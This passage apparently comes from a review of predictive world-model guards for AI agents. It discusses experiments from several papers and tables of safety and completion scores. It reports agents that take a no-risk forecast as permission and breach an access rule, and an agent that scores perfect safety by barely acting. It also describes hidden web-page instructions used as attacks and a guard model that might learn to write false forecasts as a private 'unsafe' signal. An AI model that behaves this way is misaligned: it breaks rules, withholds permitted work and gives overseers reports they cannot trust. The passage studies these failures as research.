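Many models were fairly accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky cases. This can happen when most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky and a model catches one of them without any false alarms, its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of risky cases it catches, is 20%. An evaluator who chose the most accurate model could end up with one that rarely predicts harm.

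Over longer horizons, the models declined mainly in recall and in naming the right rule. Several became much worse at both after the first action, even where their accuracy stayed about the same. The decline was not steady, and some models recovered at later steps.

Neither predicting the later action directly nor predicting the steps in between was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth office action, with the full rules available, step-by-step prediction was more accurate, but direct prediction caught more risks. Giving a model the task's own safety rules often improved recall compared with more general guidance, but a model projecting social consequences has no such rules.

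### Verdicts that ignore the forecast

A correct forecast prevents harm only if somebody uses it. To test whether the agents used their forecasts, Zhao and colleagues kept the required check for office work but altered the predictions. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about folders in the workspace. In another, they reversed the whole prediction, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky. In a third, they ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened.

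| Feedback from the check | Qwen3.5-27B: safety / completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety / completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100 / 4.7 |
| Real result of the action | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With the unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6, higher than with normal predictions, while its completion score fell to 71.9. GLM's scores moved in the same directions, but both of Gemini's fell. Zhao and colleagues take the persistent safety gains as evidence that agents don't faithfully use what predictions contain.

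The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the unrelated text replaced only the explanation. The guard still had the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could block dangerous actions. The experiment shows that an agent can stay safe without a useful explanation, but that it does its work somewhat less well.

The reversed predictions show that a safety score can be misleading on its own. Gemini got a perfect safety score of 100 while completing almost nothing, because an agent that hardly acts has few chances to break a rule. An assistant that gives advice would do the equivalent by refusing nearly every question.

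Reporting the real result of each action raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points but barely changed Qwen's and GLM's. A correct report about one action also can't prevent a violation several actions later.

Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission to proceed. In one run, an agent wrote a compliance report and then consulted the world model, which predicted no violations. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

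In a household run, the world model flagged the risk of pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip and recommended switching the strip off first. The simulator didn't allow the agent to switch it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model again identified the live strip as a hazard, but this time it rated the risk at 0.45, below the guard's limit of 0.7. The guard therefore let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

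Sun and colleagues' method can fail in a similar way, as when the revised answer about the robbery did not reflect the projected harms. But these experiments are only indirect evidence about projections of society. They involve tool-using agents, written safety rules and a few recorded steps, and society is harder to predict. A false alarm in a projection of society may also do less damage, because the assistant can add a sentence of caution to its advice, whereas a blocked agent may fail its task.

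### Better results from SafePred

*SafePred* reports much larger gains with a similar design. Its world model predicts the immediate result of a computer action and its long-term effect on the task, without simulating every step in between. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and revises both the action and its overall plan. In one example, an agent upgrades the system's own copy of Python, which gets a project running but breaks other software that depends on the old version.

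The tests used GPT-4o as the agent and the larger Qwen3-Max as the world model. HarmonyGuard, the competing guard in the table, evaluates the agent's current output without predicting what happens next.

| Guard | OS-Harm: followed safety policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed safety policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
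| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These results show that a predictive guard can improve safety and usefulness together, but they are much weaker evidence about delayed harm. All the WASP attacks are immediate risks, in which a web page contains hidden instructions to the agent. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risk, and on these the guard raised compliance from 41 tasks to all 44. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for them, but that is the rate for all OS-Harm tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%. Its other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with the guard and 10 without it.

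When several guards labeled single actions as safe or unsafe, the predictive guard was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The predictive guard wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If these mistakes were independent, an agent taking ten safe actions would face at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Weaker world models did worse, and *SafePred* attributes this to their tendency to treat reasonable exploration as dangerous.

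### Rewarding forecasts for being useful

In *JANUS*, a single guard model first writes a summary of what an agent will probably do next and then uses it to judge whether the run is safe. Training rewards a summary $S$ for two things:

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,\text{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda\, u$$

Here $\text{Sim}(S, s)$ is how closely the summary $S$ agrees with $s$, a summary of what happened next in the training run. The usefulness $u$ is the average reward for several safety judgements that the model makes after reading $S$. Each reward depends mostly on whether the judgement is correct. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness counts.

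| Weight on usefulness | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded (average of three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 56.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 68.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 46.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 12.9% |

The agent completed 68% of the harmless tasks both with equal weighting and without a guard, so equal weighting seems to have avoided over-blocking. That conclusion rests on only 97 tasks from one benchmark. At a weight of 0.75, the guard stopped more attacks, but the agent finished far fewer harmless tasks.

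A summary can match the future closely and still leave out the one file deletion that matters, so the usefulness reward directs the forecast towards events that affect the verdict. But the reward does not require the forecast to be true. Since the same model writes and reads the summary, it could learn to write "the agent deletes the database" whenever a run looks suspicious, as a private signal for "unsafe". The verdict might then be right even though the predicted event never happens. This would be a serious fault in a projection for the school head, who needs to know what to change.

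The similarity term should discourage such signals, and other results suggest that the forecasts contained real information. When the model judged without writing a summary, 12.3% of attacks succeeded. That fell to 7.2% when it used its own summaries and 5.2% when it used summaries of the real continuation. However, these tests evaluate only the verdicts, not whether the forecasts were true.

The training data also limit the result. Language models simulated even the replies from the agent's tools, and GPT-5.5 wrote the safety labels and the summaries of what happened next. More than half of the 75,180 examples were unsafe or potentially unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

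For most answers about schools or policies, a developer has no record of what followed, so it can't calculate the similarity term. Rewarding only usefulness would leave the weight at 1, which gave poor results here. The developer could use past policies whose effects economists have measured, or have people check the projected events separately from the verdict.

### Finding where the error began

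Wang and colleagues suggest tracing a failure to the first part of the process that went wrong, since later parts may only have passed the error on. If a projector correctly predicts resignations but the evaluator ignores them, a better projector won't help. For the bonus scheme, the possible starting points include these:

| First error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The staff records are three years old | Update the records |
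| Projected events | The projector expects no resignations, but several teachers leave | Correct the projector |
| Harm measure | The projection includes the resignations, but the measure counts only average marks | Add the missing harm |
| Revision | The feedback warns of resignations, but the new answer leaves the scheme unchanged | Change how the assistant uses feedback |

To find out which part failed first, a developer has to save the facts, the projected events, their ratings and both versions of the answer. Wang and colleagues note that studies of real systems often lack such intermediate records, and that a bad outcome alone can't show where the first failure occurred.

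The developer must also record which answer the head received. If the assistant first drafted a proposal for an individual bonus but sent him a revised proposal for a shared one, the school's later results should be recorded under the revised proposal. Recording them under the first would train the projector to predict that individual bonuses are safer than they are.
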